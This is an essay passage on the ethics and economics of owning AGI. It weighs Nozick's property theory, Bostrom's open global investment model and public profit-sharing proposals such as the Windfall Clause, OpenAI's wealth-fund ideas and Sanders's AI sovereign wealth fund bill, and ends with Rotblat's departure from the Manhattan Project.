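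Anthropic's history can be described as a series of fair transfers. Investors bought stakes knowing they might lose their money, employees accepted wages and stock, and customers paid for a product they could have bought elsewhere. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, objected that buying and selling transfers property titles but can't create them. A chain of voluntary sales is therefore only as legitimate as the first title in it, which for an AI company includes its claim to the training data.

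Supporters of public ownership, like supporters of private ownership, have to explain what gives the first owner a right to the property. Nozick pointed out that anyone who says a group of people jointly owns a territory or its minerals must explain why people elsewhere have no such right. Likewise, an American who wants the US government to own AGI has to explain why Americans have a better claim to it than Kenyans.

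### The drug and the waterhole

Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy. He argues that the researcher may set his own terms for selling it, because patients are no worse off than if he had never made it. But if every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, Nozick says its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

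A trained model is much more like the drug. It wouldn't exist if the developer hadn't built it, and rivals can buy similar chips, copy much of the same text and build their own. Job losses wouldn't change this on Nozick's theory, because a worker whom AGI replaces has lost out to a competitor.

The comparison would change if chips or data ran short. If one company bought so many advanced chips, or signed so many exclusive data deals, that nobody else could train a comparable model, other people would lose the use of something that had been open to them. Nozick thought a buyer would almost never corner a market this way, because the price of the remaining supply rises as the buyer accumulates more. Rising prices are less of an obstacle to a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single share sale.

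A government could also give a company a monopoly on AGI by law. Nozick argued that a patent shouldn't stop people who independently invent the same thing, and that it should expire around when someone else would have made the discovery. Leading AI companies often release comparable models within months of one another, so by this standard a legal monopoly on AGI could last only a short time. A company takes nothing from independent inventors by keeping its weights secret, but it would if it persuaded the government to ban its rivals.

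Nozick's theory is harder to apply if people come to depend on AGI and the alternatives disappear. If hospitals replaced so many doctors with one company's system that nobody could get a diagnosis without it, patients would be as dependent on the company as thirsty travellers are on the owner of the only waterhole. But the company made the system, and the doctors left because hospitals preferred a cheaper service, which Nozick treats as ordinary competition. He adds in a note that the waterhole case would be different if the owner's precautions had kept his water from drying up. Nozick would therefore probably side with the company. Readers who think desperate need is enough to limit an owner's rights have a reason to reject his theory.

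The owner of a waterhole in the desert still owns it, and loses only the right to shut people out and to charge whatever he likes. Applied to AGI, this would justify regulation rather than nationalisation, with rules something like those for electricity companies, which must serve their customers at regulated prices.

### Investors' losses and rivals' ideas

Nozick also lists practical benefits of private property. Separate owners can each decide which risks to take, and a person with a new idea doesn't have to persuade one central authority to try it. Nozick cites these benefits to argue that people without property aren't worse off under the system. The same benefits also support a case for private ownership of AGI that doesn't depend on a theory of just acquisition.

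Building AGI is an expensive gamble. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the company had failed, its investors would have lost money they chose to risk, whereas a failed government project would have cost taxpayers, including those who had opposed it.

Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If an AI system brought down a power grid, most of the harm could fall on people who had never invested. Although the risk investors take is a good reason to let them pay for development, it does little to justify letting them decide how safe the product should be.

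Anthropic's origin supports the argument about new ideas. Its founders were OpenAI researchers who worried that the company was putting commercial incentives ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). They left and started a competitor in 2021. In a country with a single national laboratory, they would have had to persuade its director or give up. Anthropic later surpassed OpenAI, largely by selling to businesses and programmers.

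Competition is best at correcting mistakes that customers notice and companies can survive. It can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. If competition leads all the companies to make the same dangerous mistake, customers can't correct it by switching between them.

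Defenders of private ownership also want to keep economic power separate from state power. A government already commands the police and the army. If it also owned AGI, its leaders might no longer need the cooperation of the many officials and soldiers who can now refuse an order. Private ownership lets critics of the government work for someone else and, if several companies survive, choose between suppliers.

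Private ownership protects people only while the company and the government can each refuse the other's demands. In practice, a private company may have little independence from the government. Lockheed Martin and Boeing are private, but the American government tightly controls their defence work because it is the main buyer, regulates their exports and can place its own staff in their factories. Furendal worries about the opposite danger, that an AI company could grow strong enough to dominate the government.

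### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed plan for private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under his proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI, people all over the world could buy shares in them, and governments would regulate the companies without owning them. His fullest example has a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp, but he takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

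AGI Corp first lists its shares on a stock exchange, as either an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. It arranges the sale so that ownership is widely spread from the start. Individuals, pension funds, charities, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including those of America's rivals, can all buy shares. No single country can hold more than a set limit, perhaps 20%.

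The company then divides its shares into classes. Every share pays part of the profits, but in Bostrom's illustration a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. The company could reserve Class B and Class C shares for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and allocate some Class C shares to founders.

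Selling shares to the whole world can still leave control with very few people. If a company had 99 Class A shares with one vote each and one Class C share with 1,000 votes, the Class C owner would have 1% of the income rights and about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be widespread too.

The host government, in this case the United States, regulates AGI Corp. It can block unsafe products, stop the company from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards, and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. Other governments can regulate what the company sells in their countries and vote any shares they hold.

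In return, the United States promises not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to make the promise credible. The company could place data centres in different countries, which would make it harder for Washington to seize everything. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, so that two-thirds of them acting together could shut down the American data centres if the United States broke its word.

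In the single-company version, the government could also subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive the laws against monopolies. AGI Corp could then pause for safety more easily, since no rival would be close behind. But this arrangement would exclude independent inventors by law, which Nozick's theory rules out. Someone who supports private ownership for Nozick's reasons could accept Bostrom's model only if it included several companies.

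Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that existing arrangements already roughly matched his model. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have brought them closer, at least on income rights, but control still differs from the model because buyers of Anthropic's shares can't outvote its founders. American law also falls short of the model on foreign ownership, because a government committee can block foreigners from buying a controlling stake in a sensitive company, and sometimes even a large minority stake.

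### Advantages over national and international projects

Bostrom compares his model with a "Manhattan Project for AGI", a secret national programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the American public would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare private ownership of AGI with equal ownership by all Americans. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. The formula is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve that shows what fraction of an asset belongs to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. If only Americans owned AGI, in equal shares, the curve would stay at zero for 95.8% of humanity and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be half of 0.042, or 0.021,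 which makes G about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so private ownership would be slightly more equal than ownership by all Americans.

This result is fragile because the figure for shares is an informed guess about all listed companies, and ownership of a young AI company is more concentrated. Financial Express lists holdings for Anthropic's seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, which is more than the company sold to the public in its offering. The Gini coefficient also doesn't show who gains. Under American public ownership, a cleaner in Ohio would own as much as a banker in New York. A shareholder model would favour the banker and leave out most people in both America and Kenya.

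Bostrom's argument about power is more persuasive. He describes a "dual veto", in which both the company and the government have to agree before a project goes ahead, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's agreement. Secrecy can weaken even democratic control of a nationalised project. Roosevelt's vice-president, Harry Truman, learned about the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died. But a dual veto restrains an owner only if the company's leaders and the government want different things.

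He also thinks foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly own, or to sabotage it. He doesn't expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects, but it might make them a little smaller or less urgent.

Two international alternatives would include more countries. One is modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that member governments run jointly. Bostrom objects that such a project would need huge public funding, take years to negotiate and be hard to keep secret with staff from all over the world. The other is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network. Its members held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and use of it. Intelsat was also a business, so it is closer to Bostrom's model than CERN is, but private investors could not take part in the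 same way.

Bostrom accepts that an AGI project like Intelsat might have more legitimacy than a foreign company, and that other countries would dislike paying tax on their profits to the United States. He mainly replies that the companies already exist and a treaty doesn't. The model is practical largely because current owners would have to give up so little. But those owners have the least reason to accept the parts that would improve most on today's arrangements, such as voting shares for outsiders.

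### Shareholders and catastrophic risk

A person with $1 billion of AI shares has the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as a person with none, but would gain far more if the technology succeeded. Large shareholders may therefore accept a risk that most people would refuse. Bostrom replies that AGI would affect shareholders' lives as well as their wealth, so they would care about more than profit. He is right, but that doesn't make their interests the same as everyone else's.

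A stock-market listing could make the mismatch worse. Bostrom imagines a company that gives up billions of dollars in profit because it sees a 40% chance that its AI models are conscious. Its managers would have to explain the decision to financial analysts every quarter. Private investors whom the founders chose for their shared values would be easier to convince.

Before Anthropic listed, its prospectus warned investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, as newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the filing also says that the company's structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance, even in the long term. thezvi nevertheless thinks the document plays down the danger and how much safety would cost Anthropic.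 The warnings give shareholders less reason to complain if the company puts safety first, but they don't commit it to doing so.

One remedy is to protect the company's leaders from shareholders, as Anthropic's founders' share does. Public benefit corporations also have more legal freedom to put other aims ahead of profit, though the law may do little to make them use it. These protections conflict with the promise that people around the world could help govern AGI by buying shares, because they reduce shareholders' say in the company's decisions.

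Regulation is the other remedy, and Bostrom's plan could weaken it. He wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they have a personal reason to defend the company against expropriation. But the shares would also give them a reason to oppose a regulator who wanted to halt a profitable release. Bostrom also expects AGI to develop too fast for ordinary rule-making, and suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. Those officials could act quickly, but they would need to own no shares.

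### Founders and early investors

Most of the gain from a successful company goes to people who owned it before the public could buy. Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega IPOs Mark a Changing Relationship* notes that the largest companies now stay private for longer, which means much of their fastest growth may be over by the time they list. Sound Ventures, an investment firm, put $35 million into Anthropic in 2023, when investors valued the company at $5.1 billion, and later added $400 million. The Los Angeles Times puts the expected value of its stake at about $7 billion, roughly 16 times what it paid. Members of the public who bought at the offering price had gained 17% after the first day. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at that price.

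Some critics object that Bostrom's model would reward the people who did most to create the danger. The usual defence is that early investors took the greatest risk, under rules that everyone knew, and that confiscating their gains afterwards would discourage investment in the next risky technology. This justifies a high return, but it doesn't show that investors needed a return of 16 times their money or that founders would have refused to take part for less than $20 billion.

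Bostrom's model allows taxes that stop short of confiscation, and he expects them to spread the gains to people who own no shares. In an early indication of the scale, Anthropic's listing brought California about $1 billion in income tax, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO delivers tax jackpot*. That is half of the state's projected budget shortfall for the next fiscal year, but less than 0.5% of its annual budget. Taxes on the company's future profits could bring in more. Most of that money would go to the United States, and people in other countries would depend on whatever it chose to give away.

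### How far pension funds spread ownership

The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and many others have no savings to invest. Bostrom says institutions can buy shares for them. Pension funds already do this on a large scale.

In *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, Randazzo (2026) calculates from regulatory filings that the 25 largest public pension funds in the United States had 8.6% of their assets in about 50 listed AI-related companies in early 2026. He puts the national total at $500 billion to $600 billion or more. Most funds acquired these holdings by buying shares across the whole market as AI companies came to make up more of it, and few set out to bet on AI. Staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund discovered this year that between 8% and 19% of its money depended on AI.

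Those totals cover far more than the companies trying to build AGI. Of the five main developers, only Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company were listed in early 2026, but pension funds had also invested privately in the other three. At least 18 American public funds held Anthropic this way before it listed, including funds for firefighters and police officers in Los Angeles. Julia Hornstein points out in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that such plans stood to benefit long before any of the proposals for a national wealth fund could take effect. Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December 2026, and funds that track the index have to buy its shares, so more savers would become part-owners without choosing to.

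The benefit to each saver is small. North Carolina's pension system committed $250 million to Anthropic, and Traders Union's *North Carolina pension fund favors AI investments over SpaceX IPO* values the stake at more than $600 million. The gain of about $350 million is large relative to the investment, but it is less than 0.2% of a fund worth around $200 billion. Many American public pensions also pay a fixed amount based on salary and years of service, so retired teachers don't automatically get more money when the fund does well. The gain mainly reduces what the government has to contribute.

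Losses also reach taxpayers through pension funds. State and local governments have to make up the shortfall if a pension fund can't pay what it owes, and Randazzo warns that a market crash could cut their tax revenue just when they needed it. This weakens the claim that private investors alone would pay for a failed bet on AGI. In Britain, the pensions adviser Isio warned beforehand that Anthropic's listing could tie even more of pension schemes' money to a fairly small group of technology and AI companies, according to Pensions Age's *Anthropic IPO could expose pension diversification ‘blind spot’*.

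Pension savers get even less control than income. Fund managers usually cast the votes, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares this to citizens letting representatives decide for them, but citizens can vote their representatives out. A teacher can't easily move her pension to a manager who would vote differently on AI safety. At Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, the founders could outvote the fund managers on most questions anyway.

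Foreign savers can take part, though on a much smaller scale. Swedbank's pension funds in Estonia obtained about €6.26 million of Anthropic shares in the offering through a Swedish asset manager, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026). Individual Estonian investors could not buy in the offering. A farmer in Malawi is unlikely to have a pension fund that could buy for her. Her government could try to buy shares, but 1% of Anthropic would have cost about $13 billion at the end of its first day of trading, more than many low-income countries' governments spend in a year.

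## The case for private companies that share their gains with the public

Pension funds spread the gains from AI only to people who have pensions. A more direct method would leave AGI companies privately owned, with founders and shareholders in control, and give the public a right to part of the companies' income.

This arrangement would keep the practical benefits of private investment and competition. It would also give people who own no shares some compensation for the use of the digital commons and some protection if AGI replaced their jobs. The proposals differ enormously in how much companies would give up, and the largest would give the public votes as well as money.

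### A contract to share exceptional profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a contract that an AI company would sign before anyone knew whether it would succeed. The company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The paper sets the profit thresholds as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so they rise as the economy grows. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

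Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe about $11 billion in the lower bracket and $240 billion in the next one. The total of $251 billion is about a tenth of its profits, or $31 for each person alive.

A company has some reason to promise early that it will share any windfall. The promise costs little while a windfall looks unlikely, it may please employees and the public, and it may make governments less inclined to take more later. Because the promise is a contract and not a national tax, the money could go to people in any country.

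Under the clause, as under a profits tax, a company owes nothing while it reports no profit, however valuable it becomes. Most later proposals would have companies give shares instead.

### Altman's proposals from 2021 to 2026

Sam Altman set out a much larger scheme in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Its main tax, as Gardels summarises it in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, would require companies above a certain valuation to pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a national fund. Altman also wanted a 2.5% annual tax on privately held land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution.

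Altman estimated that this tax would pay each of 250 million American adults about $13,500 a year within a decade. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, and he assumed that both would double, for a total of $160 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that total would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 per adult, but Altman's figure is lower because he expected the tax itself to lower those values. The money would have come from the whole economy, including supermarkets and farmland.

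The levy would also have transferred much of each company's ownership to the public over time. Each year's new shares would have reduced the existing owners' stake to 97.5% of what it had been. If the fund and the citizens had kept every share, the public would have owned about 22% of each company after 10 years and half after about 28.

OpenAI returned to the idea in a policy paper dated 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. But the paper does not specify the fund's size, and it leaves governments and AI companies to work out where its initial money would come from.

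OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory. Gardels considers them more ambitious than anything politicians had produced, but Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the Intelligence Age is a policymercial* calls the paper marketing presented as policy. That criticism is partly fair for the wealth fund, because the proposal has no funding source and so doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

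The 5% stake that Altman discussed with the Trump administration is more definite. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, in early conversations, OpenAI executives suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's. It was unclear whether the other companies agreed. The levy Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken as much from OpenAI in two years and continued after that.

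### Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026, two weeks before the Financial Times report. The bill would take far more than the companies have offered, but his summary of it cites their own support for wealth funds, including Anthropic's proposal for national funds with stakes in AI.

The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. It applies to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would have to pay within 90 days of the law taking effect or, if later, of reaching the threshold. A company with other businesses would also have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Alphabet would have to decide in that time how much of Google's search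 engine counts as AI.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Some seats would go to people with expertise in AI safety, privacy or large investment funds, and one to a labour representative. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

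The commission would also vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His bill therefore goes beyond sharing the gains to partial public ownership.

With half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. It might have much less power at Anthropic, where a single share holds the founders' 50.1% of the votes and Sanders's summary gives no rule for dividing it. If the founders kept that share and the fund received half of the ordinary voting stock, the commission would have only about 25% of the votes on general matters.

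The threshold could also discourage new companies. An investor in a start-up with $150 million in AI sales would know that if sales grew by another third, the existing shareholders would lose half the company. The start-up might hold down its sales, or sell itself to a larger company that had already paid the tax. A levy that rose gradually with size, as the Windfall Clause does, would avoid this sudden loss.

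### What each person would receive

| Scheme | Size of the public's claim | Who pays | Votes for the public | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | 1% to 50% of profits above 0.1% of world output, in the illustrative schedule | Companies that choose to sign | None | Worldwide, but only after exceptional profits |
| Altman's equity fund (2021) | 2.5% of company value and 2.5% of land value each year | Large companies, in shares; landowners, in cash | Not specified | About $13,500 a year per American adult after a decade, on Altman's assumptions |
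| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Returns could go directly to citizens |
| 5% stake (reported July 2026) | 5% once, worth $42.6 billion from OpenAI | OpenAI, and other American AI companies if they agree | Not known | About $6 a year per American from OpenAI's shares, at a 5% payout |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | 50% once, worth an estimated $7 trillion | AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI receipts | Yes, through a commission | About $1,000 a year per American, if the whole 5% payout goes on cash payments |

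Sanders's estimate is easy to check. A fund worth $7 trillion that paid out 5% would distribute $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The same money divided among all 8.2 billion people alive would come to about $43 each. Sanders would pay only Americans, although he justifies the bill by appealing to humanity's collective knowledge.

The 5% stake in OpenAI would produce far less. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would distribute $2.13 billion. Each American would get about $6 a year, or 26 cents if the money were shared worldwide. Sanders's payment is more than 160 times as large because he would take 50% rather than 5%, from companies that together are worth about 16 times as much as OpenAI. If all the companies in his estimate gave 5% instead, each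 American would receive about $100 a year.

These sums depend on the fund being able to turn shares into cash. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none, so a fund that had to pay out 5% of its value every year would probably have to sell shares. If Sanders's fund sold 5% of its holding each year and received no dividends, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The fund could still grow in dollars if share prices rose fast enough, but the public would lose voting power as the fund sold shares to pay the public's dividend. The commission could press the companies to pay dividends instead, which would leave them less money for computing power and safety research.

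Sanders's office also claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, so it couldn't lose an investment. But if the shares lost half their value, the fund would too, and the $1,000 payment would fall to about $500.

### Nayebi's model of when AI gains become shareable

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) starts with a large fixed payment to everyone and works out how productive AI would have to become before a government could fund it from AI income. The payment is 11% of American GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. That is roughly nine times what each adult would get if Sanders's $350 billion were divided among adults only.

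The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. Nayebi assumes that 42% of tasks are open to automation, that this fraction never rises, and that AI creates no new kinds of work. Tasks of the two kinds are poor substitutes for each other, so human work such as care and supervision remains a bottleneck. He also assumes that running AI safely and legally uses up 60% of the income from it. The required productivity on automatable tasks, γ*, is then:

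γ* = [b / (Θ(1 − c)M)]^σ

Here b is the payment as a fraction of GDP, Θ is the fraction of AI income that the public captures, and c is the fraction lost to costs. M combines the terms for automatable tasks, general productivity and the stock of capital. The exponent σ, which Nayebi sets at 0.66, measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another.

At current American tax rates, which Nayebi represents as a public capture of 14.5%, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on automatable tasks. If the public captured 33%, AI would have to be 3.2 times as productive. Capture can come from taxes, licence fees or publicly owned shares, which are equivalent in the model.

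Full nationalisation adds less because γ* falls more slowly as capture rises. At 100% capture, the same formula gives a requirement of about 1.6. The first 18.5 percentage points of extra capture therefore lower the requirement by 2.4, and the remaining 67 points lower it by only 1.6. Nationalisation could also raise costs. If c rose from 60% to 70%, the same public share would bring in a quarter less money.

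At any given level of AI income and costs, each additional percentage point still brings a government the same amount of money, so doubling the public's fraction doubles its revenue whether the fraction starts at 10% or 50%. Further increases do less and less to shorten the time a country would have to wait for better AI, but this matters only if the country has already settled on the size of the payment.

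The 5.6 figure also fails a simple check. If the government captures 14.5% of the 40% of AI income that remains after costs, it would need AI income of 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.4), or 190% of GDP, to obtain 11% of GDP. Income from capital is part of GDP, so it can't exceed 100%. At 33% capture, the required income is 83% of GDP, which is possible but would leave little for wages. At full capture, it is 27.5%. Another oddity is that raising γ in the model's production equation lowers output when capital and labour are held fixed. In effect, γ measures more the shift of income to capital than the productivity of AI.

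Nayebi presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast, but these problems make its thresholds unreliable even for that. His broader claim that public capture matters is stronger. With costs at 60%, the public would have to capture at least 27.5% of AI income to fund the payment, even if that income made up the entire economy. No improvement in AI could therefore fund the payment at today's tax rates. A smaller payment of 5% of GDP would be much easier to fund.

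In the model, sharing profits also conflicts with lowering prices. When a few companies dominate a market, they earn larger profits, and the government can collect more. Competition reduces those profits and gives customers cheaper AI. A wealth fund that owned only AI shares would give the public an interest in high prices, which is a poor bargain for households that spend more on AI than they receive in dividends.

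### Enforcing a promise

A company that becomes rich enough to owe billions of dollars under a voluntary pledge will have a strong financial incentive to escape it. OpenAI's history suggests how this can happen. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its October 2025 reorganisation, before any returns had exceeded it.

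A signed contract is stronger than a policy, but it may still be hard to enforce. *England & Wales & Windfalls* argues that English courts would probably not award enough damages to compensate the organisation entitled to the money, and in many situations would not order the company to keep its promise. The clause could then be practically unenforceable. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by the same author, considers writing a method for calculating damages into the contract, but warns that a court might strike it out as a penalty. The author was a law student and recommended getting a barrister's opinion, so these objections are tentative, but they are a reason to draft the clause carefully.

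Shares are easier to enforce because the company hands them over before it becomes rich. The fund then has the same legal rights as other holders of that class of stock. It would still need protection in case the company moved its best technology into a business in which the fund held no shares. Tax law can deal with some attempts to escape. Sanders's bill, for example, would keep taxing a company that moved its headquarters abroad while its managers stayed in the United States.

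Neither method helps if the company grows as powerful as Furendal fears and can ignore the courts.

### What Norway and Alaska owned first

Supporters of AI wealth funds often cite Norway and Alaska, but both governments owned their oil before they shared the money from it. The Norwegian state owns the oil under its part of the seabed. It collects revenue through stakes in oil fields and through taxes of up to 78% on oil companies' profits. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, the largest oil field in North America, and since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Permanent Fund.

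The US government doesn't own OpenAI's models in this way. It would have to take shares from investors, employees and the OpenAI Foundation, who would probably sue. Opponents of Sanders's bill could argue that it takes private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. Sanders calls the levy an excise tax, and courts would have to decide whether it is one. Public pension funds would also lose half their holdings in any company that paid the tax.

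One reply is that the public already owns the digital commons, which is comparable to Norway's oil. But Norway knew how many barrels it was selling and what each was worth, while nobody can say whether the commons justifies a public share of 5% or 50%. A company can also train its next model abroad, which isn't possible with an oil field.

A government can instead charge for things it does control. Nayebi suggests royalties on scarce computing power, licence fees and public stakes in infrastructure. The United States has already tried something similar with exports. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that a January 2026 rule required companies selling certain AI chips to China to give the US government part of the proceeds, estimated at 15% to 20%.

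Buying shares at the market price would avoid the dispute over prior ownership. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the holding was worth as much as $61 billion before falling sharply to about $41 billion. That is an excellent return, but taxpayers would have borne the loss if Intel had failed. Buying shares at the market price would also fund only a small dividend. If the government borrowed $42.6 billion at 4% to buy 5% of OpenAI, interest would use up $1.7 billion of the $2.13 billion payout, leaving just over $1 for each American.

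The oil funds are also far larger per person. Alaska's had more than $89 billion in 2025, or about $120,000 for each resident, while Sanders's would have about $20,000 for each American. Both oil funds spread their money across many businesses, and Norway's invests only abroad. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so its dividend would fall in an AI crash. OpenAI's proposal for a diversified fund is better on this point.

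### Dividends and taxes

Evidence from Alaska gives some support to Furendal's view that people accept a dividend more readily than redistribution through taxes. In a 1999 advisory referendum, about 83% of voters opposed letting the state government spend part of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings. A welfare programme funded by income tax would probably not win that much support in a conservative state.

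But popularity has not fully protected the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the annual budget. The fund now pays for a large part of Alaska's public services. In 2025 each eligible resident received $1,000, less than 1% of the fund's value per person. Norway sends its citizens no cheques and spends the money through the ordinary government budget.

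American politicians would face the same choice. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that Sanders's bill allows spending on housing and other public needs as well as direct payments. Every dollar spent on housing would reduce the $1,000 cheque. Public services might do more good for poor households, but they wouldn't give people income directly from ownership, which is what makes a dividend easy to defend.

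The people who fund a dividend may be harder to win over than the people who receive it. Alaskans didn't have to take oil shares from anyone, but investors who could lose half of an AI company would have the money to campaign against the law. An annual levy like the one Altman proposed in 2021 might provoke less resistance because investors could plan for it, and a 5% gift from the companies would provoke even less. However, funds that are easier to create also seem likely to pay less.

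### Buying political protection

OpenAI discussed giving the government a stake while the government was deciding how to regulate it. Ziady reports that the White House had asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* places the news of the talks in the same week as an executive order giving the government oversight of AI models before release. A company in that position might hope for gentler regulation from a government that owns part of it.

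OpenAI might also hope that a 5% gift would help it avoid Sanders's 50% tax. At the company's March valuation, the gift would cost its shareholders about $43 billion and the tax about $426 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the tax by more than about ten percentage points. If other companies gave the same percentage, as Altman has suggested, the gift wouldn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

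The timing doesn't prove this was the motive. Altman advocated a much larger equity fund in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Engadget cites a CNBC source who said Altman first approached the Trump administration in 2025. He could sincerely believe in sharing the gains and also see the political advantage.

The deal is easier to judge by its terms than by OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI asked for lighter regulation or protection from lawsuits in return, the public would be giving up something valuable for about $6 a person each year. If an independent fund received the shares without conditions, the public would gain a little money and OpenAI would gain only goodwill. Even then, a government that owns shares is no longer a neutral referee, as the policy analyst Tad DeHaven argues in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

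### Where the proposals stand

Neither the stake nor the bill has produced a fund. In late November 2026, Mint still described the OpenAI stake as something Altman had discussed in July, and no agreed terms had become public. The Financial Times's sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress. The administration has acquired its other shareholdings without such an act, according to DeHaven, but those belong to the government. A fund that paid citizens a regular dividend would need a law setting who qualifies and how much they receive.

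In June, Donald Trump said he planned to meet AI executives to discuss giving the public a stake in their companies. In November, he said it was probably not too late to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, but no deal with the company had followed.

Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law before then. Republicans control both chambers, so Sanders will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

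## What the people who build AGI owe to everyone else

None of these funds exists yet, and even the largest would leave founders and researchers to decide whether they should build AGI at all. Some think they should refuse to work on it, or quit. Others take part because they want careful people in the lead. A few would build AGI only if the public had authorised it through a legitimate process.

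### Refusing or leaving

The usual precedent for leaving is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War. His reason for joining was much like the one many AI researchers give today. Rotblat recalled convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one (quoted in Miller 2005). He never imagined that the Allies would drop it, even on Germans.

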